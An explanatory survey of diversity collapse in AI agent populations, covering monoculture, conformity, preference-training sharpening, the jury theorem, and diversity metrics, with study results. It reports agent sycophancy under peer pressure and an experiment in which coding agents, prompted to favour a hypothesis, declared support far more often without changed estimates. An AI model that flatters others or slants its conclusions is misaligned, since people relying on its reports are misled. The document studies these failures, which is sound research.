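# Diversity collapse in populations of AI agents: causes, measurement, defences and the link to correlated failure

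## What diversity collapse means and why independence matters

Diversity collapse is a fall in the variety of what a group of AI agents produces, does or chooses, to the point where extra agents add little. Suppose a company has ten agents review a contract, and each misses an error three times in ten. If the agents err independently, all ten miss it about six times in a million. If they are in effect one reviewer running ten times, all ten miss it three times in ten. When all ten miss the error, the company receives ten clean reports either way and cannot tell from them whether the agents were independent.

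### Agents, policies and populations

An AI agent is a system that observes an environment and acts on it, usually towards some goal. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar definition to organisations that deploy such systems. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes, normally by assigning a probability to each available action. A population is a set of agents that work on the same task, play against one another or serve the same function.

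In a trained population, training changes the agents' policies. It may use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm makes rewarded actions more likely, or self-play, in which agents learn by playing copies or earlier versions of themselves. A developer can create a prompted population without further training by running several instances of a large language model (a neural network that predicts how a text continues) side by side, with added instructions, tools and some form of memory.

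Most language models are trained in two stages. Developers first train a network on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They then post-train this base model to follow instructions, using human ratings or rewards for correct answers. When the finished model writes, it gives every possible next token a score z, and the software draws a token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the sampling temperature. When T is near zero, the software picks the top-scoring token almost every time. Higher temperatures spread the choice over more tokens.

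Researchers often compare the resulting texts by converting each into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Two contract reviews with very different embeddings may still overlook the same clause.

### Three routes to sameness

Ten near-identical reviews can have different causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. The simplest is mode collapse, in which one model's outputs concentrate on a few typical answers. For example, a user who asks a model for a title ten times may get almost the same one each time, although hundreds would work. This would happen even if the model ran alone.

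Monoculture is the reliance of many agents on the same or very similar models. Reid and colleagues attribute it to how the system is specified. In their hypothetical example, five agents in a fraud-detection system handle transaction monitoring, pattern analysis, risk scoring, compliance checks and alerts. All five are fine-tuned variants of one model. Fraudsters find wording that the underlying model consistently misclassifies, so all five agents pass the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. The agents share this flaw before the first transaction arrives, without influencing one another. Buying models with different names only partly solves the problem, because such models often have the same architecture, much of the same training text and similar post-training methods.

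Mode collapse and monoculture can each occur without the other. A model sampled at a high temperature may word its answer ten different ways but misread the same clause each time. It is also possible for two unrelated models to each repeat themselves word for word but disagree with each other on every case. Training can also turn a varied population into something like a monoculture if all its agents learn from the same reward against the same opponents.

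An agent conforms when it shifts its answer towards those of other agents because it has seen them. In another invented case from Reid and colleagues, a panel of agents drafts a plan to market a new product. One agent pushes social-media campaigns early on, the others fall in with it, and trade shows and business partnerships drop out of the plan. Reid and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree at the expense of accuracy. They also describe a feedback loop in which each agent that agrees adds to the pressure on those that have not. Visible votes can have the same effect without any discussion.

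Researchers can tell the two apart by questioning the agents separately, then again after they have seen one another's answers. Agreement in the separate answers cannot be conformity. Reid and colleagues suggest counting how often agents abandon an initially correct position when they face an incorrect majority. In practice the two routes compound. If several agents share a misconception from their training data, their debate starts with a wrong majority and then strengthens it.

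Writers on agent systems often use the term groupthink here. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised it in the 1970s to describe close-knit human groups whose members suppress dissent in favour of agreement. The term fits software loosely, because groupthink presupposes a member who holds back a doubt, and an agent may never have produced a dissenting answer. An experimenter can observe an agent changing its answer after exposure to others without settling whether it suppressed a doubt.

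Discussion can improve agents' answers even as it makes them more alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who deliberate share their sources, so their judgements become more similar, but each judgement is based on more sources than before. An agent improves if it drops a wrong answer because another agent quoted the relevant clause, but gets worse if it drops a right answer because seven others disagreed. Measuring agreement before and after discussion is not enough to distinguish these cases without an answer key.

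### The jury theorem

The classical argument for having many reviewers is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If the voters all have the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and their successes are statistically independent, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows through odd sizes. With nine independent voters, each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

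Voters who never meet may still not be independent, because common causes can correlate their votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions such as noise or heat. All of these causes are stronger among agents. Ten AI reviewers that never exchange a message still process the same contract, probably under the same instructions and perhaps with identical weights. The resulting correlation is usually positive, because one agent's error is evidence that something in the case misleads them all.

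One repair is to assume independence only after holding the common causes fixed. Among contracts with the same misleading passage, for example, each agent's success might be independent of the others'. This makes the independence assumption plausible, but agents may be right less than half the time on those contracts, which would violate the other assumption, that each agent is right more than half the time. If so, adding agents makes a correct majority less likely. Nine independent voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only about 27% of the time.

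Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann's version of the theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows for this and puts a ceiling on the group's accuracy. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the shared circumstances favour the correct answer, plus half the share in which they favour neither answer. If one contract in five misleads the whole panel, adding more agents of the same sort will not raise the majority's accuracy above 80%.

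### The effective number of agents

How much a panel loses to correlation has a simple first answer, which comes from the variance of an average. Score each of N agents 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. Let every score have the same variance σ², and let r be the correlation between any two scores across cases. The variance of the average score is the sum of all variances and covariances divided by N². There are N variances of size σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of size rσ², so

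Var(average) = (σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)r).

An average of n independent scores would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of agents:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

Ten agents with a correlation of 0 count as ten independent agents. At a correlation of 0.3 they count as 2.7, and at 0.7 as 1.4. Adding more correlated agents barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent agents can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.3 that limit is 3.33, and a hundred agents count as 3.26. A correlation of 0.3 is plausible, since Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured average correlations between 0.33 and 0.39 in the errors of nine models on three sets of language tasks.

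Kohli credits the formula to a 1965 work by the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Decision analysts reached the same idea while studying panels of human experts. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and they called the upper bounds on precision "remarkably low". According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, a later paper on agreement between judges, Clemen and Winkler computed the error variance that remains after a decision-maker hears several equally correlated experts, then solved for the number of independent experts that would leave the same variance.

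Kohli notes that the formula assumes roughly equal correlations between all pairs. Consider a panel of four exact copies of one model and six unrelated models. The average correlation over its 45 pairs is 0.13, which gives an effective number of about 4.5. That figure is right for a plain average of the ten scores, but someone who spotted the copies and counted them once would have seven independent opinions. A better rule for combining votes could use these differences between pairs, which a single average correlation omits. As a check, Kohli also divides the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. When all pairs are equally correlated, that eigenvalue is exactly 1 + (N − 1)r and the two counts are equal, so a wide gap between them indicates that the correlations vary. For the panel with four copies, the second count is only 2.5.

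A second limit is that the effective number describes variance, not the chance that everyone fails at once. If the ten contract reviewers all return one shared verdict in three cases out of ten and work independently in the rest, the correlation between any two is exactly 0.3. An error slips past all ten about 9% of the time, up from six in a million if they always worked independently. A naive calculation with 2.7 independent reviewers gives a figure near 4%. Other patterns of dependence with the same average correlation would give different figures, and the literature surveyed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes models in which pairwise correlations cannot capture the dependence at all. The effective number is a good first estimate of a panel's redundancy, but it should not be used in a safety calculation as a count of independent reviewers.

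### Functional and response diversity

The correlation r measures how far agents succeed and fail together, so it can stay high among agents that look very different. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use ecology's distinction between functional diversity and response diversity. Functional diversity is variety in what the members of a system do. Response diversity is variety in how members that do the same job react to the same disturbance. A meadow with pollinators, grazers and decomposers has functional diversity. Its pollinators have response diversity if, for example, a cold spring kills one kind of bee and spares another.

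Redundancy protects a system only when it comes with response diversity. The five fraud-detection agents had functional diversity, since each had a different job, yet one phrasing defeated them all. The same could happen to the ten contract reviewers if a developer gave each its own role, such as checking figures, dates or liability. Such roles may well widen the range of errors that the group catches. But they leave only one agent checking for each kind of error, and if all ten run on one model, a sentence construction that the model misparses can make them all fail together.

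Tieman and Markou conclude that diversity should be defined relative to the system property it is meant to protect. On this view, the number of model providers a system uses is weak evidence of its diversity. They would compare whole configurations, including each model and its instructions, memory, tools and interaction history. This seems right, but it makes diversity harder to assess, because a group diverse enough to catch arithmetic errors may not be nearly diverse enough to catch a forged signature.

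### When agents should agree

Convergence is a problem only when a task needs exploration, robustness or independent checks. If ten agents add up a column of figures and all return the correct total, their identical outputs are harmless. Agents can agree simply because they are all correct, so raw agreement is poor evidence of collapse. Agents that must coordinate on a file format, a meeting time or a side of the road do better when they all make the same choice, whatever it is. An organisation may also have good reasons to run one model throughout, such as the easier maintenance and more predictable behaviour that Reid and colleagues mention.

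In exploratory tasks, many answers may be acceptable and nobody yet knows which is best. The jury theorem does not apply because no answer counts as correct in advance, but ten copies of one proposal are still little more useful than one. According to research on collective adaptation that Tieman and Markou summarise, rapid sharing of information helps a group spread a good solution but can also make it settle quickly on a mediocre one.

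Even when a task calls for independent checks, adding different agents can lower accuracy if they are less competent. If three independent agents are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the best agent alone.

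## Why copies of one model behave alike

Copies of one model share the same weights, so given the same prompt, each copy has the same probability of giving any particular answer. Their outputs differ only because tokens are sampled at random. The probability that two copies agree is the sum of p² over all possible answers, where p is the probability of each answer. If a model is equally likely to choose any of fifty story titles, two copies choose the same title 2% of the time. If it has a 90% chance of choosing one particular title, they agree at least 81% of the time. Post-training tends to concentrate probability on fewer answers, which makes copies agree more often.

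### How preference training sharpens a distribution

In a common form of preference training, people rate answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn higher predicted ratings, while a penalty keeps it close to a reference model, typically an earlier version of itself. Without the penalty, the best-scoring model would always give the answer with the highest predicted rating.

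Let p(y) be the reference model's probability for answer y, q(y) the trained model's probability, and R(y) the reward. Training maximises

average of R(y) − β × average of log(q(y)/p(y)),

where both averages run over the trained model's answers. The second average, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from p, and β sets the price of moving. At the optimum, shifting a sliver of probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so R(y) − β log(q(y)/p(y)) has the same value for every answer. Solving for q gives

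q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(R(y)/β).

If raters rewarded only quality, equally good answers would keep their original proportions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also reward familiarity, since psychologists have found that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias and write the reward as

R(y) = u(y) + α log p(y) + ε,

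where u(y) is the answer's true quality, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. The noise cancels because it is the same for every answer. Substituting the rest gives

q(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × exp(u(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Any positive α makes the power γ greater than one, which favours answers that were already common. Suppose two equally good answers have reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and γ is 3. Their cubes are 0.216 and 0.064, and dividing each by their sum gives trained probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23. Two copies then agree 65% of the time, up from 52%. The chance that ten copies all give the same answer rises from 0.6% to 7.5%.

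The effect is much stronger when there are many good answers. Suppose one title has a probability of 10% and forty-five others have 2% each. With the same power of 3, the first title's probability rises to about 74%, and the chance that two copies agree rises from 3% to 54%.

Among equally good answers, a power of 3 acts like a sampling temperature of one third. Raising the temperature to undo this would also weaken the exp(u(y)/β) term, which keeps bad answers rare. Software also applies temperature to each token rather than to whole answers, so the text tends to become incoherent at high settings.

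Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings. Raters still tended to find the more typical answer, the one to which a base model gave a higher probability, more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

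These estimates support a positive α more strongly than they support any particular value of γ. Correctness is only part of quality, and a clearly organised answer may be both more probable and more useful. Zhang and colleagues also fitted α to the log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. γ also depends on β, which developers choose.

If the argument is right, a more accurate reward model would not help, because it would reproduce the raters' bias more faithfully. More ratings would not help either, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026).

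Both supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and preference training can narrow a model's output. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from Tulu 3, an open model family with a checkpoint for each training stage. Their score was 100% minus the average similarity between the poems' embeddings. It fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, then to 10.8% after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The larger drop came with supervised fine-tuning, although off-topic poems may account for part of the base model's score.

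Other results on supervised fine-tuning differ. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and only preference optimisation reduced it. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, some models were more varied than their target data. The training examples probably matter a great deal. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's habit of writing about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Reinforcement learning can also reduce a policy's randomness, even without human raters.

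### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues reason that a sharpened model retains much of the variety it had before sharpening, and that the form of the request determines which kind of response is most likely. A request for a joke about coffee returns the most typical joke, and a request for five returns a typical list. If the user also asks for the probability of each joke, which they call verbalized sampling, the model should return something close to the distribution it learned in pretraining. A variant asks only for answers with a probability below a threshold such as 0.10, and lower thresholds give more variety.

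For poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct requests. After direct preference optimisation, Tulu 3 kept about two-thirds of the base model's diversity with the method, compared with 24% with direct requests. Larger models gained more than smaller ones, and the basic version of the prompt somewhat reduced the quality of the smaller models' output. On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state, models using the method produced more of those answers and almost never gave a wrong one.

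How much the probabilities contribute is less clear. Human raters scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes averaged 1.83 when the model was asked for one at a time, 2.93 when it was asked for several, and 3.01 when it was also asked for probabilities. The probabilities helped more with poems, where the three scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports a less favourable independent test on simple questions with many answers. When each model could give up to 100 answers, simply asking for all of them produced 92% of the correct answers with Llama 8B and 93% with GPT-4o. The original verbalized-sampling prompt produced 89% and 78%. Much of the benefit seems to come from putting many answers in one output, where the model can avoid repeating itself.

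Ten agents that each run the same prompt may produce ten similar lists. It is safer to generate one list and have ordinary software, rather than the model, give each agent a different item, because models that can state a distribution often cannot sample from it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a paper on this failure, lists several corrective prompts, one of which tells a model that it produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs.

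### Similar answers from different models

Using different models would add little variety if training had concentrated their output on the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for this convergence in more than 70 models. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and chose 100 for close study, including requests for a metaphor about time and a motto for a social media page. Each model answered every request 50 times at a temperature of 1.0, with the least likely tokens excluded, which slightly reduces variety. The researchers then measured the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated.

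In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, whose descriptions of the same iPhone case shared whole phrases. Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

Answers to different requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but they share no topic, so almost any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison using answers from 43 of the original models. They paired answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. A between-model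 average of 0.71 is therefore weak evidence that two models have the same ideas. However, pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so some excess similarity remains.

Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly by having a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. It was a river in 90% of the 2,150 metaphors from the original models and in 80% of a new set of 750 from 15 newer models. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters, one around rivers and the other around weaving, but weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the original answers. The rest were spread across many rare ideas. A sharpened distribution would look much like this, with one answer dominant and the others still possible.

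The strongest rewordings of the request reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, averaged over twelve topics. But the effective number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so the rewording mainly shifted answers among ideas the models already used.

Neither team could show that the models are less varied than people. Human writers might also heavily favour the river of time, a metaphor at least as old as Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but discarded it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

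### Whether personas restore variety

A developer can try to separate copies of one model by giving each a persona, a description of a person to imitate. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 1,144 personas from 26 attributes, including age, country, politics and hobbies. Eight models completed a 44-item personality questionnaire as each persona. The human data for comparison came from 2,058 people in the United States.

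Each completed questionnaire is a point in a space with 44 dimensions, and Xiao and colleagues describe the resulting cloud of points with three measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of human neighbourhoods that contain at least one persona. A neighbourhood is a sphere around one participant that reaches as far as that participant's kth-nearest human neighbour.
- **Uniformity** uses the Hopkins statistic, A/(A + B). A is the total distance from randomly placed points to their nearest personas, and B is the total distance from sampled personas to their nearest fellow personas. Random scatter gives about 0.5, and tight clusters push the value towards 1.
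- **Complexity** estimates the number of independent directions in which neighbouring points vary. Personas strung along a curve would score about 1, even if the curve passed through most human neighbourhoods.

| Population | Coverage | Hopkins statistic | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
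| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

None of the eight models matched the human participants on all three measures. Qwen3-4B's personas reached most human neighbourhoods but varied in half as many directions as people did. MiniMax-M2-Her's personas varied in more directions than people did, but almost all of them fell outside the human range. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 did little to bring the models closer to the human participants.

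The models that followed their personas most closely also exaggerated them. Group differences in human personality are usually 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations. Every model whose scores closely tracked the assigned traits separated its high-trait and low-trait personas by more than six standard deviations, and Qwen3-32B averaged 13.7. The prompts may explain some of this, because the personas had only three levels for each trait (low, neutral and high). They are unlikely to explain all of it, because Qwen3-32B's answers also formed clusters when it received profiles of the 2,058 real participants.

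Further training for role-play narrowed the range of answers to the questionnaire. CoSER-Llama-8B, which is Llama-3.1-8B with additional training on literary characters, gave the middle answer to 84% of the items, and its coverage was about a third of the original model's. On a set of moral dilemmas, however, it had the widest range of answers of all eight models, so a population that has collapsed on one task may still be varied on another. Xiao and colleagues tested mostly open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and none of the leading general-purpose proprietary systems.

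Training that targets particular groups may work better than persona prompts. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared persona prompts with versions of a model fine-tuned for ten groups, such as liberals, Germans and people over 30. Without either method, the model gave the same answer every time to 10 of the 193 survey questions. This happened on 6 to 17 questions with persona prompts, depending on the group, and on 0 to 7 with the fine-tuned versions.

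### Matching and differing on purpose

Similar defaults would matter less if agents could diverge when a task required it. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this with 16 models and 301 people in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. Participants answered twelve open questions, such as naming a city or a colour, under one of three conditions. Some only had to give a valid answer, some were promised a reward for matching an unseen partner, and the rest were promised a reward for differing from one. People could earn a $1 bonus, while the models were only promised a reward in the prompt. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

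| Partners | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The models responded to incentives. They named the number 1 in about 6% of cases when they had no reason to match, and in 79% when they were rewarded for matching. They were far better than people at giving the same answer, but far worse at giving different ones. Gemma 3 27B was an exception, as its copies agreed about 92% of the time in all three conditions. At the other extreme, copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed only 11% of the time when they were rewarded for differing.

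The models' written reasoning usually included a sensible strategy for differing: pick something obscure. This fails when both partners are copies, because the same reasoning tends to lead both to the same obscure answer. Identical players who can't communicate need to randomise. If both chose uniformly from n options, they would pick the same one in one game out of n on average.

Ballestero and colleagues next had each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Copies using this procedure agreed 12% of the time, less than half the earlier rate. The models could clearly produce enough valid answers, but they still did not pick among them uniformly. Raising the temperature to each model's maximum reduced agreement slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Giving the copies personas based on the human participants made them behave somewhat more like people,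 but people were still much better at differing from one another.

These experiments used models available in November 2025. Models that reason at length before answering were better than the others at giving different answers. Newer systems may have narrowed the gap.

### Varied methods and shared verdicts

Copies are more likely to diverge on a long task than when naming a city or a colour, because a long task involves many choices and even a small chance of differing at each one adds up. In the earlier example with a power of 3, two copies made the same choice between two answers 65% of the time. Over fifteen independent choices like that, they would match on every one only about once in 700 attempts.

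Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found considerable variety when they ran Claude Code and Codex, two agents that write and execute code, 20 times each on the same research question. The question was whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, which 73 human research teams had already studied with the same data. In each run, the agent designed an analysis, carried it out and wrote a conclusion, with no memory of the other runs.

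Claude Code fitted 1,058 statistical models. Codex fitted 359, close to the 342 from a random sample of 20 human teams. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the statistical models on 174 decisions about data and method. They scored each pair by dividing the number of decisions the two shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. The median score was about 0.45 among Claude Code's statistical models and among those of the human teams, but 0.70 among Codex's. Codex therefore ran about as many analyses as the human teams, but its analyses were less varied.

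The estimates nevertheless mostly agreed. Most could not be distinguished from zero, for both agents and for the human teams, and the agent concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in only 2 of the 20 Claude Code runs and 3 of the 20 Codex runs. Copies of a model can thus analyse data differently and still get similar results. This agreement may be harmless, since everyone analysed the same data, but no one knows the true effect, so a shared error would look the same. On one outcome, a composite scale of support for social policy, both agents' estimates differed from the human ones in the same direction. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that both agents built the scale from a more uniform set of items than the human teams did.

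Variety of method also gave little protection against a bad instruction that every copy received. In a further experiment, the prompt told each agent to select the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis. The number of Codex runs that declared support for the hypothesis rose from 3 to 5. For Claude Code it rose from 2 to 18, although the estimates barely changed. In 12 of the 20 Claude Code runs, the plan set no criterion for reaching a verdict, and at least 10 of those runs declared support. Checking only whether the 20 analyses used different methods would not have revealed this shift in their conclusions.

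## Measuring the diversity of outputs and behaviour

A population can be varied in one respect and uniform in another. The coding agents, for example, used different methods but reached the same verdicts. A diversity score therefore means little unless the researcher states what it compares. The simplest measures need only a list of answers. Others need embeddings of the answers, or access to the agents' policies to see how each agent would act in the same situation.

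### Counting answers

When answers fall into clear categories, Shannon entropy measures how evenly the agents spread across them. If p is the share of agents that give a particular answer, the entropy is

H = −(sum over answers of p × log p).

Ecologists calculate the effective number of species in a habitat as exp(H), where H is the Shannon entropy of the species' proportions (Friedman and Dieng, 2022, *The Vendi Score*). The same formula gives the effective number of answers in a group of agents. Ten agents with ten different answers score 10, and ten that all agree score 1. If five agents give one answer, three give another and two give a third, the score is 2.8.

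Entropy depends only on how concentrated the answers are. When the biased prompt raised Claude Code's declarations of support from 2 of 20 runs to 18 of 20, the effective number stayed at 1.38, even though the majority verdict had reversed.

Measuring diversity also requires deciding which answers count as the same. Ten free-text contract reviews are almost certainly ten different strings, so exact matching would give them the maximum diversity score even if all ten reported the same fault. A person or a language model can instead label each review by its content, much as Schaeffer and colleagues did with metaphors for time, but the score then depends on how fine the labels are.

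### Distances between embeddings

Embeddings let a researcher measure diversity without labelling the texts. The mean pairwise distance, which Zhang and colleagues used to score poems, is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of texts. Another measure is the average cosine distance between each text's embedding and the mean of all the embeddings. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) used both in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a study of research proposals written by groups of agents.

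The two measures are less different than they look. Let n be the number of texts and s the average similarity between pairs. If every embedding has length 1, the texts' average similarity to the group's average is

√((1 + (n − 1)s)/n).

For a fixed n, this depends only on s, so both measures rank sets of equal size in the same order, and reporting both adds almost no information. The two measures gave the same ranking for the five ways of organising agents that Chen and colleagues compared.

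Average distance also becomes less sensitive as variety grows. Suppose a large set of texts is split equally among unrelated ideas, and the distance is 1 between texts on different ideas and 0 between texts on the same idea. The mean distance is 0.5 with two ideas, 0.75 with four and 0.875 with eight, so each doubling of the number of ideas adds less.

Friedman and Dieng use toy items that differ in shape and colour to show a second weakness of mean distance. The same weakness can appear with research plans that differ in topic and method. Two plans count as fully similar if both features match, half similar if one matches, and dissimilar if neither does. In one large set, half the plans are surveys about health and half are experiments about schooling. In another, all four combinations of these methods and topics are equally common. The mean distance is 0.5 in both sets, although the second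 contains four kinds of plan and the first only two.

### The Vendi Score

The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced, carries the idea of an effective number over to items that are partly alike. The researcher puts the similarities between n items in an n × n matrix K, with 1s on the diagonal, divides it by n and finds the eigenvalues λ of the result. Each eigenvalue is roughly the share of the set that lies along one independent direction. With a suitable similarity function the eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of the answer shares in the entropy formula:

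Vendi Score = exp(−(sum of λ × log λ)).

If two of three answers are identical and the third is unrelated to both, the rows of K are (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the eigenvalues of K/3 are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The score is 1.89, the same as the effective number from answer entropy for the same two-to-one split.

Suppose that all three answers differ but every pair has a similarity of 0.8. K then has one eigenvalue of 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6 and two of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Dividing by 3 gives 0.867, 0.067 and 0.067, and the score is 1.62. The score is 2 for the set of research plans with two kinds and 2.83 for the set with four, a difference that the mean distance did not show.

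*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of measures, in which higher orders give more weight to the common kinds of item. The version above has order 1. At infinite order, the score is n divided by the largest eigenvalue of K. If all pairs have the same similarity s, this equals n/(1 + (n − 1)s), which is the formula for the effective number of agents with similarity in place of error correlation. Kohli's eigenvalue check on the panel of judges was the same calculation, but it compared the judges' errors, whereas the Vendi Score here compares the content of the texts.

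The Vendi Score is more useful for comparing populations than for counting the ideas in one. Schaeffer and colleagues' metaphors built on different ideas typically have a pairwise similarity of 0.71. Three answers with that similarity score 1.87, slightly less than three answers of which two are identical and the third has zero similarity to them. A Vendi Score of 1.87 from embeddings therefore does not mean that the agents had fewer than two ideas.

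### Comparing how trained agents act

The Vendi Score can measure the diversity of any set of items, given a suitable similarity function, and *VendiRL* (2025) applies it to the skills of reinforcement-learning agents. However, researchers can often compare trained policies directly through the agents' action probabilities.

McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) introduced expected action variation in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* to measure how differently the agents in a population behave. They run the agents through a game to collect a pool of states, then sample each agent's action repeatedly in every state to estimate its action probabilities. The total variation distance between two agents in a state is half the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities. If one agent turns left 90% of the time and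 right 10%, and another turns left 30% and right 70%, the distance is (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6. Expected action variation is the average of this distance over all states and all pairs of agents, and ranges from 0 to 1. The published pseudocode omits the halving, which anyone reusing it should restore.

McKee and colleagues describe the result as the probability that two randomly chosen agents act differently in the same state. This description is exact only if the agents never act at random. For example, two identical agents that each turn left or right with equal probability will act differently half the time, even though the distance between their policies is 0.

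One study measured populations of different sizes in four games: gathering apples that regrow slowly if players take too many, steering through crowded routes, cooking in pairs, and playing capture the flag in teams. It tested the agents' performance by matching them with agents from other populations.

| Game | 2 agents | 4 agents | 8 agents | Effect of larger populations on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
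| HarvestPatch (apples) | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 | None found |
| Traffic Navigation | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.18 | None found |
| Overcooked (cooking) | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.54 | Higher reward |
| Capture the Flag | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.44 | Higher skill rating |

Larger populations were more varied even though nothing in their training rewarded variety. Different starting weights and separate exploration probably both contributed. But the diversity score did not predict whether variety would help. Populations of eight agents had a higher score in HarvestPatch than in Capture the Flag, but only Capture the Flag showed a benefit. McKee and colleagues note that different actions can lead to the same outcome, which payoff-based measures of strategy try to account for.

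Total variation distance treats actions as unordered categories. If one robot always steers at 10 degrees and another always at 11, their distance is 1, the same as if the second steered at 90. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) avoid this in *System Neural Diversity* by using the Wasserstein distance. If each agent's action distribution is pictured as a heap of sand spread along a line of possible actions, the Wasserstein distance is the least effort needed to reshape one heap into the other, where effort grows with the amount of sand and how far it has to move. The distance is 1 degree between robots steering at 10 and 11 degrees, and 80 degrees between robots steering at 10 and 90.

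Bettini and colleagues use a version based on squared distances. For two normal distributions over a single action, such as speed, it equals

√((difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²).

Suppose two delivery robots choose their speeds from normal distributions. In the open, both distributions have a mean of 1 metre per second and the same standard deviation, so the distance between them is 0. Near an obstacle, one has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while the other has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The distance is now √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. If the two situations are equally common, the average distance is 0.25 metres per second.

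System Neural Diversity is the mean of this average over observations across all pairs of agents. With two robots there is only one pair, so the score is 0.25. The observations come from running the agents on their task, because their behaviour in situations they never met in training may be meaningless. The score has no upper limit and depends on the scale of the actions, so comparisons between different tasks are unreliable.

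Bettini and colleagues tested the diversity score on simulated robots that had to reach assigned goals. With four robots, the score fell as more of them shared a goal and approached zero when all four had the same one. The reward reached the same level in every case, so it could not have been used to detect the drop in diversity.

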